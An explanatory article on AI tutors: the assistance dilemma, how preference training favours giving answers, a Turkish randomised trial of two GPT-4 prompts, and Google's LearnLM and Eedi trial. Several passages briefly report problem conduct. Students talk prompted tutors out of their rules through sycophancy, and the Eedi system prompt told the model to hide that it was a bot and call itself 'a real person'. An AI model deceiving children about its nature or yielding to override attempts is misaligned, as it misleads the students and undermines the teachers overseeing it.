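# Language-model tutors and what parents and schools want children to learn

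## What educators want from a tutor and what an assistant does by default

A language-model tutor is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to help students learn through conversation. Many students use a generalist assistant, which its developer has trained to help with almost any request, from cover letters to chemistry worksheets. A specialised tutoring model has had further training in how to teach. Either kind may reach the student through a deployer, meaning the school, company or ministry that sets up the model and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the student's messages.

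For decades before language models, developers built computer tutors out of hand-written rules, and each tutor covered a fixed set of lessons. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Google's first long report on teaching with its Gemini model, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) put the development time at 200 to 300 hours for each hour of tutoring. These programs could hardly stray from the syllabus because they contained little else. A generalist assistant can discuss nearly everything a school teaches and a great deal that it does not, so somebody has to restrict it to a narrow curriculum, meaning set content taught in a set order by set methods, sometimes with a set view of contested subjects.

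### How much help is too much

Suppose a class has learned to solve quadratic equations only by factoring, and a pupil's homework includes x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The pupil looks for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to −5, finds −2 and −3, rewrites the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, and reads off x = 2 or x = 3. The teacher set the exercise so that the pupil would work out the two numbers, not because anyone needs the answer.

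When a pupil gets stuck and asks for help, too little help can leave them guessing or giving up, while too much lets them copy out a correct solution without practising anything. The education researchers Koedinger and Aleven named this the assistance dilemma in 2007, after years of experiments with rule-based tutors. On LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* page, they place it at the centre of the "education wars" between advocates of direct instruction and drill and advocates of discovery. They expect neither side to be simply right, because the best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. A complete worked solution may be the best help on the day the class first meets factoring, but two weeks later it takes away the practice the exercise is meant to provide.

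So a tutor that always withholds the answer is no better than one that always gives it. Teachers usually ask for scaffolding, which is help that lets a student do a task they could not yet do alone, and that the tutor later withdraws. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) turned this idea into five criteria for a single reply to a student's mistake in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*. The reply should be factually correct, recognize the mistake, address the misunderstanding behind it, withhold the final answer and be clearly worded. The criteria allow the tutor to reveal a sub-step when the student needs it.

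### Why an assistant answers at once

A generalist assistant gets its default behaviour from two stages of training, both of which favour giving complete answers.

In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In help forums and answer keys, answers follow questions, so the most likely continuation of a question is an answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) give this question-and-answer format as one of two reasons why models tell instead of teach. Good tutoring, by contrast, is rarely transcribed. In 2024 Jurenka and colleagues knew of only four openly available datasets of human tutoring, all with serious flaws.

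The other reason is preference training. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer then uses reinforcement learning to shift the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores higher. This matters for teaching because the score usually covers one whole response, without counting later turns, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Training on long conversations does not by itself change this. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) reports that standard methods treat all the earlier exchanges in a conversation as fixed context and optimise only the last reply.

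Some invented numbers show the effect. Let r(x, y) be the score of reply y to conversation x. Suppose raters would give a clear full solution of the pupil's equation 0.9, and the bare question "which pairs of numbers multiply to 6?" 0.5. Training on r makes the model more likely to give the solution. Suppose also that a pupil who works through the question has a 70% chance of solving the next equation alone, against 40% for a pupil who read the solution. That difference shows up several turns later, or the next day, and is not counted in the question's score.

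Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, make the general point that a run of high scores for single replies need not add up to a good conversation. Their remedy scores a reply m by the expected value of the whole conversation it leads to:

MR(m) = E[R\*(h, m, f)]

Here h is the conversation so far, f is the turns still to come, and R\* rates the finished conversation against the user's goal. They estimated the future turns by having another language model play the user. After they trained a small open model this way, a judge model's rating of its interactivity on a document-editing task rose from 46 to 92 out of 100. Instructing the model without this training to ask more questions raised the rating only to 62. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds a similar look-ahead term for the same reason.

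Taking a longer view would not make the model a teacher, though. For maths problems, Wu and colleagues' R\* rewards a correct final solution and penalises length. A pupil who types in an equation at ten at night seems to want the same thing, and the quickest way to provide it is still to give the answer. A reward for teaching would have to measure what the student can do afterwards, which Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tried to do with simulated students in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*.

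*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the default is in practice, using the chat logs of 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university. The students did their programming assignments with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whose whole system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The study sorted 14,637 replies into five levels of help. The third column below applies each level to the factoring exercise.

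| Level of help | What the reply does | For x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | Gives a complete solution, ready to use | "x = 2 or x = 3", with working | 55.2% |
| Explaining | Sets out an approach that the student must still apply | How to find the two numbers and what to do with them | 40.3% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant idea or to the place of an error | "Try factoring" | 0.3% |
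| Prompting | Asks the student to think or try, without direction | "What have you tried so far?" | 2.0% |
| Minimal | Offers no real help with the task | "Good luck!" | 2.2% |

The true share of complete solutions is probably higher than 55%, because the automatic classifier mistook solutions for explanations far more often than the reverse. But the data come from one course and one rather old model, and findings about university students with code to hand in may not apply to fourteen-year-olds with algebra homework. It is also unclear from the logs whether the default did any harm. The average level of help a student had received added almost nothing to predictions of later exam scores, but 95% of replies were in the top two levels, so help varied too little to reveal much about its effect.

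### Three gaps between the reply and the aim

Suppose the pupil asks a generalist assistant to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. By default, it might put a = 1, b = −5 and c = 6 into the quadratic formula, get x = (5 ± √(25 − 24)) / 2 = (5 ± 1) / 2, give the solutions x = 3 and x = 2, check both and offer to do another. It might instead factor, since the numbers are easy, or show both methods. The reply would be correct, but the teacher would have wanted a much shorter one that reminds the pupil to look for two numbers with product 6 and sum −5, asks which pairs multiply to 6, and then stops until the pupil answers. If the pupil comes back with 2 and 3, the assistant should next ask about the signs.

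The default reply solves the problem instead of teaching the pupil how to solve it, as the teacher wants. It also uses the quadratic formula before the class has reached it. A pupil who has a method that works on every quadratic may see no reason to practise factoring, and may hand in working that the teacher did not ask for and cannot use to see what the class has understood.

An assistant can have one of these gaps without the other. A full solution by factoring would stay within the syllabus but do the pupil's work. A series of questions that led the pupil to the quadratic formula would be Socratic tutoring (teaching mainly by asking questions), but it would still introduce material from next term's chapter. An evaluation that checks only whether a tutor withholds answers would pass this second response.

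A gap in values occurs when the model treats a contested subject differently from the school or the family. Equations don't raise this problem, but it can arise when a pupil at a Catholic school asks when human life begins. The school teaches one answer, while a generalist assistant will more likely survey several and endorse none.

The gaps also have different causes. Training produces the gap in method. The gap in content and order is largely due to a lack of information, since a prompt like "solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" doesn't indicate which chapter the class has reached. Learners and teachers at workshops in the UK told Jurenka and colleagues that both human and AI tutors were unfamiliar with the details of particular syllabi and exam boards. On values, people would still disagree about whether a model should adopt the school's position even if the model were given that position word for word.

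### Whose wishes count

At least six parties have a stake in a tutor's reply: the student, the parent, the teacher, the school or state that sets the curriculum, the deployer, and the developer that trained the model. They often want compatible things, but when they do not, there has to be a way to decide whose instruction prevails.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the "developer" (the customer who builds a product on the model, so usually the deployer), then the user's. Any of these can override most defaults. The company notes that a user's goals may not match the developer's, as is often the case with homework. Parents and teachers have no rank of their own, so their wishes count only if the deployer writes them into the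 standing instructions or if they are using the model themselves.

Adult learners whom Jurenka and colleagues interviewed wanted a tutor that did not give away too much, because they took pride in doing things themselves. However, there were only three of them, all volunteers with an interest in programming, so they may have been easier to teach than most students. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, looked at 9,490 chats from nine datasets, five of which came from chatbots in real use. Real students often ignored the tutor's guiding questions and steered towards their own goals, which they can do with a machine without embarrassment. Neagu and colleagues do not count this as failure in every case, since a student may only want to check a result. But a student who wants the tutor to do the whole task can send much the same messages. Jurenka and colleagues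 left open whether training should follow learners' preferences, educators' or some mixture, a question that overlaps with the larger argument over who should decide what a child learns.

### Four means of steering

The easiest way to make an assistant tutor is through the system prompt. A deployer can write that the class has covered only factoring and that the tutor must ask one question at a time and never state the final answer. Jurenka and colleagues found that prompting worked for simple matters, such as vocabulary suited to the pupil's grade, but that most teaching was too subtle to spell out and results were inconsistent. They also cited evidence that learners could talk a prompted tutor out of teaching, because models tend to agree with whoever is typing. Those were the models of early 2024, and later ones follow instructions better. By December of that year, Google's follow-up,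 *LearnLM* (2024), concluded that prompting would likely remain the best way for makers of educational products to specify behaviour, because good tutoring varied too much across ages, subjects, cultures and philosophies for one definition to fit.

The developer may also limit how far a prompt can change a model's treatment of contested subjects. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use its system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages but does not require customers who build on its models to follow the same principles, so a school's own chatbot has more room to take a side than ChatGPT does.

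Retrieval means looking up approved documents and placing them in the model's input so that it answers from them. Google's ShiffBot, an experiment with the programming teacher Daniel Shiffman, fetched relevant parts of Shiffman's video lectures and sent students to those videos instead of answering from the model's general knowledge. Retrieval can narrow the gap in content and order but not close it, because a model given the right chapter can still use material from outside it, such as the quadratic formula.

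Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies. For example, Petukhova and colleagues had a strong model write good tutor replies and another model make them worse on one criterion at a time. They then trained smaller models on 29,390 pairs of replies to prefer the good version. Training can change habits that a prompt doesn't. But it requires data and expertise that few schools have, and it gives every class that uses the model the same idea of good teaching.

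Finally, the deployer can add controls outside the model, such as restricting the chat to certain hours or pages, capping the number of hints, blocking replies that contain the answer, or showing the transcript to a teacher. The idea predates language models. Some rule-based tutors made pupils wait before the last and most explicit hint. Pupils can't talk their way past these controls, though they can avoid them by using another assistant.

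### How to read the results

A tutor may follow its instructions and still not help students learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a synthesis of research on language-model tutors, points out that keeping to a teaching style or a limit on help is not evidence that the learner benefits. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random which students, classes or schools get the tool. This spreads keen and reluctant students across both groups, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is due to the tool.

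Researchers usually report that difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If test scores have an SD of 15 points and the group with the tool averages 3 points more, the effect is 0.2 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD moves a student ranked in the middle of a group of 100 past about four others, and 0.2 SD moves them past about eight. The same figure can mean different things depending on what the comparison group did instead and whether students still had the tool during the test. If they did, their scores partly reflect the assistant's help.

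## One model with two sets of instructions: maths practice in Turkish high schools

An assistant can raise students' scores while they are using it and lower them once they lose access to it. The best-known evidence comes from Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at one large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now an old model.

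About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's maths. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

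Only the practice part differed between classes. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. The rest also had laptops with a chat window connected to one of two versions of GPT-4, which the researchers called GPT Base and GPT Tutor. A teacher and a staff member watched so that nobody opened another website.

### The two prompts

The two chat windows looked identical and used the same model. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study, prints the system prompts for one eleventh-grade problem, in which students must find the line through A(−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

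The GPT Base prompt is a few sentences long. It gives the model the goal of tutoring the student, adds "Please follow the student's instructions carefully", and states the problem. GPT Base was therefore not quite an assistant without instructions. When a student typed "what is the answer?", it typically gave the solution.

The GPT Tutor prompt fills most of a page. Its general rules require the model to ask for the student's work before helping, to give as little information as possible at first and more if the student still struggles, and never to give the full solution. The model must ignore requests to role-play or override these rules, and discuss only the problem. It may confirm whether an answer is correct. If the student suddenly gives a correct answer, the model should ask for an explanation.

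A teacher's notes on this one problem appear below the rules. The teacher solves it in four steps: find the slope of the given line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have equal slopes, write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), and simplify to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The teacher suggests opening with a question about the slopes of parallel lines, warns that some students will read the slope off the x term and answer 2, and explains how to respond. The notes also cover students who start from 2x − 3y + c = 0, a sound approach that still requires finding c. Notes like these give the model the class's method, so it does not have to infer which chapter the class has reached.

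Özge Kabakcı, a co-author who had chaired the school's maths department, led the writing of such notes for all 57 practice problems, with help from a part-time colleague who had also taught there. They followed the Ministry of Education's syllabus, and the researchers fitted the notes into a template. At the same rate, a full semester in three grades would need notes on about 380 problems. That is a lot of work for one department, though it requires a teacher rather than a programmer. The template also allowed mistakes. The printed example describes a lesson on conditional propositions, a topic in logic, but then sets a problem about straight lines.

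### Practice scores and exam scores

The table gives average scores out of 100. The figure for each GPT group is the textbook group's average plus the tool's estimated effect, adjusted for earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions.

| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
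| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

The problems were hard, so the 17% fall amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, or 0.19 SD. Its size depends on the analysis. The simple comparison of averages that Bastani and colleagues registered in advance gives a fall of 3.5 points, or about 11%, and their other checks give falls of 4.1 to 6.9 points.

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not measurably change exam scores. The margin of error for the exam effect runs from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD, so a large benefit is unlikely. One plausible reason for the difference is that students could use GPT Tutor to check their answers. They could keep trying until they got an answer right, which would raise their practice scores whether or not they understood the idea.

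Students misjudged both tools. The GPT Base group did worse on the exam than the textbook group, but afterwards did not think they had done worse or learned less. The GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done better. When asked how many minutes of exam time they would trade for the assistant's help, the GPT Base group offered about two minutes more than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group offered nearly four more. A school that relied on a satisfaction survey would have judged both tools favourably.

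### Copying, or wrong answers?

The chat logs may explain why the GPT Base group fell behind. In the first session, 67% of the group's opening messages on a problem were either the pasted question or a request for the answer, and in the fourth session 62% still were. Among students with GPT Tutor, the share who opened by pasting in the question fell from 31% to 13%, and by the last session the most common opening message was the student's own attempt at an answer. They also sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer with the tool in each session.

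Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Another possible explanation is that GPT Base taught them incorrect maths. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made arithmetic errors in 8%. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its prompt and rarely made such mistakes.

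To separate the two explanations, they estimated how the effect of GPT Base on an exam problem varied with its error rate on the matching practice problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates give

effect on exam score = −0.035 − 0.029 × L − 0.099 × A

where L is the share of replies with a wrong method and A the share with wrong arithmetic. At the average error rates (L = 0.42, A = 0.08) the formula gives −0.055, which matches the overall fall. With no errors at all it gives −0.035. So about two thirds of the harm would remain if the model were always right, which favours the crutch. But the standard error of that remaining figure is 0.027, too large to exclude zero. The logs and the formula agree, and neither settles the matter alone.

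### What the comparison isolates

The model, chat window, problems and room were the same for GPT Base and GPT Tutor, so the difference between them must come from the text that preceded the student's first message. In the registered comparison, the GPT Tutor group scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than the GPT Base group, a difference that chance would not readily produce. This is better evidence for the value of the prompt than the lack of a gap between the GPT Tutor and textbook groups. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) considers only the comparison with the textbook group, and concludes that the trial suggests but does not establish that the design of the interaction can reduce the harm.

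The trial cannot show which difference in the instructions mattered. GPT Tutor's instructions prohibited full solutions, supplied correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, and left out GPT Base's order to follow the student's instructions. A deployer who copies the rule against full solutions but omits the teacher's notes is using a combination the trial did not test. The students also could not open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab during the trial, though they could at home.

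### Later experiments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes close to repeating the GPT Base half of the trial. In its first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an assistant that would give a solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used it did worse and were less persistent. Some of that may be annoyance at losing the tool unexpectedly, whereas the Turkish students knew that an exam was coming.

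The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o with no tutoring prompt. All the students then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

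The students with AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later, and their unaided second essays were 0.24 SD better. Judging by the GPT Base results, they should have done worse. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes found more cheating on the first test among students with AI access, and estimated that it could account for up to a third of the gain on that test. That cheating cannot directly explain the better results a week later.

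Both trials can be right, because the Turkish students were practising a procedure they had already been taught, which GPT Base could do for them, while the Middlebury students were meeting a topic for the first time and mostly asked ChatGPT to explain it. Contractor and Reyes classify 61% of those who used AI as working with it, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Students who had AI do the work handed in better first essays but had lost that advantage a week later. This fits the crutch explanation, but the evidence is weak because students chose how to use the tool and 9% of users is about seven people. The classification is also unstable, since the July version put 32% of users in the group that had AI do the work.

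The Middlebury trial does not overturn the Turkish finding, but it shows that unrestricted access does not harm learning everywhere. The danger seems greatest where the assistant can do the exercise that builds the skill, as it can with much school homework. The students also differed, and motivated undergraduates at a selective college may be more likely than fifteen-year-olds to ask for an explanation rather than the answer.

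Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, all of which tested students without AI at the end. The average effect, with their own results included, was a gain of 0.18 SD. The GPT Base result from the Turkish trial, at −0.19 SD, was the worst of the 22, so it is an extreme case rather than the typical effect of giving students a chatbot.

The same comparison gives mixed support to the other half of the claim, that guardrails help:

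| Students | Guided or restricted AI | Open access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school, maths | −0.01 SD | −0.19 SD |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | +0.86 SD | +0.09 SD |
| Munich undergraduates, programming | −0.07 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Berlin undergraduates, economics | +0.13 SD | +0.34 SD |

The engineering students were restricted to a structured way of writing prompts and the Munich students to a tutor that gave scaffolded help, while the Berlin students had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the assistant. Limiting access therefore does not guarantee learning. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), a pilot in a programming course, likewise found no difference in assignment results between scaffolded and open AI, though assignments reveal less about what students have learned than an unaided exam does.

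A larger trial tested whether structured help can produce the gain that GPT Tutor did not. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 6,000 American middle-school students using a maths practice platform. Co-author Alp Sungu also worked on the Turkish trial. AI help after a mistake made students more likely to succeed on their next attempt. On a test a week later, the gains were only marginally significant and appeared mainly where students also had to show mastery before moving on. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites the Turkish result as support for the design of Khanmigo, which also withholds answers.

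### Longer use, other schools and newer models

The study covered only four sessions at one well-off school, which limits how far its results generalise. In the main sample, 77% of students had two parents with college degrees, and 62% had private tutors. The tool's novelty might also have distorted how students used it, although requests for answers barely declined over the four sessions.

Two studies of longer, unrestricted use of AI suggest harm, but neither was a randomised trial. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months, using differences in when they took up AI. After adoption, homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The full loss on entrance exams appeared only after about two years. Students who were already losing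 interest in school may have taken up AI sooner, which would exaggerate the estimated harm.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers eleven quarters of work on a commercial maths platform after ChatGPT's release. According to FutureEd, students' performance on word problems fell in supervised exams but rose when they were unsupervised. Performance on graphing problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot, showed no such decline. This difference is evidence against a general decline in maths skills, although the researchers could not see whether any particular student had used AI.

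A newer model would make far fewer errors on school maths than GPT-4 did. That would remove one source of harm and make the teacher's worked solutions less necessary, but it would also make copying more rewarding. In *StudentBench* (2026), newer models given only two general prompts planned lessons, wrote problems and tutored students for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Their students gained as much as those of human tutors. However, every AI tutor in that study was instructed to teach, so the results do not show what students would do with a newer model that simply follows their orders.

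## LearnLM: Google's tutoring model and its merger into Gemini

In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor was a generalist assistant with a page of teaching instructions in its system prompt. Google instead trained a model to teach. Its LearnLM project produced a separate tutoring model in 2024, soon changed the training's goal, and in 2025 merged the result into Gemini, the company's main generalist model.

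### Giving up on one definition of good teaching

Jurenka and colleagues presented the first version, LearnLM-Tutor, in May 2024. Because prompting had proved unreliable, they trained Gemini 1.0 on example tutoring conversations. Teaching experts wrote some of these, and language models generated others, most of which staff checked by hand.

Somebody still had to decide what kind of teaching the examples should show, and LearnLM-Tutor would then teach that way in every class. Jurenka and colleagues admitted that education research gave them no agreed list of best practices, because most studies look at small groups of similar learners in narrow settings, and because teaching methods combine in more ways than anyone can test.

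Schools, education companies and government agencies then wrote to Google about what they needed, and the team interviewed more than 20 of them. *LearnLM* reports that these organizations wanted different and sometimes contradictory things from a tutor. Most often, they asked for a model that would follow their instructions, such as not giving away the answer, even when a student tried to get round them. If Google had trained a separate model for each customer, it would have had to maintain them all, and they would have fallen behind as Gemini improved.

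So the team stopped trying to define good teaching and trained for what it calls pedagogical instruction following. The deployer describes the teaching it wants in the system prompt, and the model should teach that way, even if Google's experts would have chosen a different method.

### How the training works

The first stage again uses example conversations, but each now opens with its own system prompt describing the teaching in that conversation. If the prompt calls for one question at a time, the tutor in the example asks one question at a time. The prompts have to be specific. The model learns to ignore a vague prompt, such as "be a good tutor", because it doesn't help the model predict what the tutor does next.

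The second stage is preference training, in which Google's raters judged replies by how well they followed the system prompt. The usual score r(x, y) of reply y to conversation x in effect becomes r(s, x, y), where s is the deployer's instructions. A full solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can then score well under one set of instructions and badly under another. Google's team found this stage much more effective than the examples alone, because raters can pick up fine differences in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation. However, the raters still labelled single turns, so the score doesn't measure any later learning.

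Google mixed both kinds of data into Gemini's general training instead of adding a teaching stage at the end. This is possible because the tutoring examples include teaching prompts, from which the model can learn when to withhold an answer and when to give one. Without these prompts, the tutoring examples would conflict with the far more common examples in which an assistant gives the answer. Training on everything together also keeps the model from losing other skills, such as factual accuracy, while it learns to tutor.

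One of Google's test scenarios comes from an introductory programming course. Under the system prompt, the model must keep replies brief, guide the student towards the solution and never hand over code. The prompt includes two threats to "fire" the model for giving too much away. The student has written a program that counts vowels, consonants, capitals and lower-case letters. For the sentence "Am I a better coder than Steve Jobs?", it reports 9 vowels and 27 consonants instead of 11 and 17. The student pastes in the code and asks why it doesn't work.

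The program has two faults. Its list of vowels contains only lower-case letters, so the program misses the A and the I, and it counts every character not on the list as a consonant, including the spaces and the question mark. By default, an assistant would probably return a corrected program. Under this system prompt, a good reply might only ask what the program does when it reaches the A in "Am". Once the student has seen that problem, the tutor can ask about the question mark. If the student writes "just fix it", the tutor should still not give the corrected program, because Google trains Gemini to put the deployer's instructions above the user's.

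In another scenario, which calls for nearly the opposite approach, an undergraduate is preparing for a debate on nationalism. The system prompt tells the tutor to open with an overview, ask what kind of help the student wants and follow the student's requests. A tutor with one fixed style would not satisfy both deployers.

### Rating the teaching

To test the model, Google had experienced tutors play students in 49 scenarios like these, talking first to one model and then to another. Other experts read the transcripts and rated them against a list of statements. The statements include "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly" and "The tutor does not withhold information unproductively", so a model can lose marks for helping too much or too little (the assistance dilemma). Others cover the length of replies, whether students find their own mistakes, and how the tutor responds to frustration.

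None of the 25 statements in the 2025 version of the list covers whether the tutor kept to a syllabus, a gap that matters for a narrow curriculum. In principle, a model trained to follow teaching instructions should follow "use only factoring" as readily as "don't give the answer", but these ratings would not show whether it did.

The December 2024 results compare LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model Google built it from. Both received the same system prompts, so any difference comes from the teaching data. On a scale where zero means no preference, the experts who read the transcripts preferred LearnLM by 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, 11% over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 31% over OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the experts who had played the students had no clear preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The extra training therefore made a modest difference, noticed mainly by the experts who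 read the transcripts. Neither Google's 2025 comparison nor its two school trials repeated this test.

### The merger

Google put some of the teaching data into Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and into Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in the spring of 2025. By the end of 2025, it was telling developers who wanted LearnLM's abilities to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025, it added Guided Learning to the Gemini app, a setting similar to OpenAI's Study Mode in which the model works through a topic with questions and small steps.

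The merger means that schools using Google's models largely don't have to choose between a tutoring model and a general one, because Gemini has had LearnLM's training. The tutor also improves whenever Gemini does, whereas a separate tutoring model based on Gemini 1.5 would have been out of date within months.

The drawback of the merger is that someone has to turn the tutoring on. Jurenka and colleagues built LearnLM-Tutor only for tutoring, but Gemini 2.5 tutors when a system prompt instructs it to or Guided Learning is on, and students who would rather have the answer can open an ordinary chat. A deployer that wants tutoring therefore needs both good instructions and a way to keep students from switching away. The merger also makes the training for tutoring harder to evaluate, because the tutor can no longer be compared with a separate plain model of the same generation.

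### Google's comparison of five models

In May 2025 Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with four rivals. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, 2025) describes the method, which again used 49 scenarios. First, 189 educators played students and held 1,333 pairs of conversations without knowing which models they were talking to. Then 206 experts read the transcripts and chose the better tutor in each pair, with about three experts judging each one.

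Excluding ties, the experts preferred Gemini to GPT-4o in 82% of comparisons, to OpenAI's o3 in 74%, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, and to ChatGPT-4o, the version then running in the ChatGPT app, in 61%. They complained that the other models gave solutions too readily and let students go off topic.

The educators playing students, however, rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally on how well they had helped them reach their learning goal. "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", one wrote of ChatGPT-4o, but added that it was no good as a tutor. The Turkish students similarly misjudged their tools. A company that tuned its tutor to users' ratings would risk training it to go back to giving answers.

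Google ran the comparison in which its own model came first. It chose the scenarios, wrote the system prompts and devised the rating list, after training Gemini to follow prompts of this kind. Blind rating keeps the experts from favouring a brand, but it cannot correct for a test that suits one model. Google also tested the underlying models without any tutoring settings their makers had built, and the version of GPT-4o it used was nine months old. Even so, many deployers want a model that keeps to teaching instructions through a long conversation, and Gemini's lead is unlikely to have come entirely from the choice of scenarios. It is less clear how much of the lead came from the teaching data, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was also newer and stronger than some of its rivals.

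A narrower test showed much smaller differences. On a set of maths tutoring chats from Khan Academy, an American non-profit that makes online lessons, Gemini recognised 80% of students' wrong answers as wrong and Claude 81%. At that rate, either model would miss about one mistake in five and so could not help the student learn from it.

### Tutoring with a teacher in the loop: the Eedi trial

To measure learning itself, Google ran its first randomised trial in schools from May to June 2025 with Eedi, a British maths platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The students used a late version of the separate LearnLM model, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

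Eedi's platform supplied much of what a general assistant lacks. Each wrong option in its multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, so a student's choice indicates what has probably gone wrong. The system prompt gave LearnLM the question, the student's answer, explanations of the error and of the correct answer, and the student's predicted score. It also included instructions to use a "clipped, Socratic style", ask one question at a time, and not give the answer. In the trial report's example, a Year 9 student has to evaluate 2r² − 4r when r = −2. The prompt includes the working, 2 × 4 + 8 = 16, so the model does not have to work out the answer itself.

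The prompt also instructed LearnLM to hide from students that it was a bot, and suggested reminding rude students that they were talking to "a real person". The reminder was partly true because a person checked every message, and the students had heard beforehand that tutors might use AI. But the prompt shows that a deployer's instructions can cover much more than teaching method.

Eedi randomly assigned 91 students to receive written hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. It then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor could send, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts before the student saw it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

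The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji, the figure is 76.4%. A later review of the edited drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44% of edits), because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood or had had enough. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone.

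| Success rate after a mistake | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Each unit on Eedi builds on the one before, so the last row is the best test of whether the help carried over to new work. There, students in LearnLM sessions did 5.5 percentage points better than those with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was actually better. This result is encouraging for a small trial, but not conclusive. The evidence for an advantage over written hints is much stronger.

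One explanation comes from the Mr Barton Maths podcast *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*, which featured Bibi Groot of Eedi, who co-led the study. It is that LearnLM kept asking Socratic questions where human tutors, pressed for time, cut the student's thinking short. This fits with interviews in which several tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from the drafts. It fits less well with the edits, because supervisors changed the pace of about one draft in nine, often by cutting the questioning short themselves. Students were therefore tutored less persistently, and perhaps better, than they would have been by LearnLM alone.

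Stanford SCALE's summary, *Research Notes*, interprets the results as suggesting that AI can be a reliable instructional tool on its own. The trial does not support that, because no student talked to LearnLM without a teacher in between. Supervisors approved 74% of drafts unchanged, but if edits fell at random, only about 23% of sessions with five drafts would have needed no change (0.744⁵ ≈ 0.23). Most edits were small, and many students would have coped without them. But a tired or irritated student may leave, and supervisors were there to prevent that.

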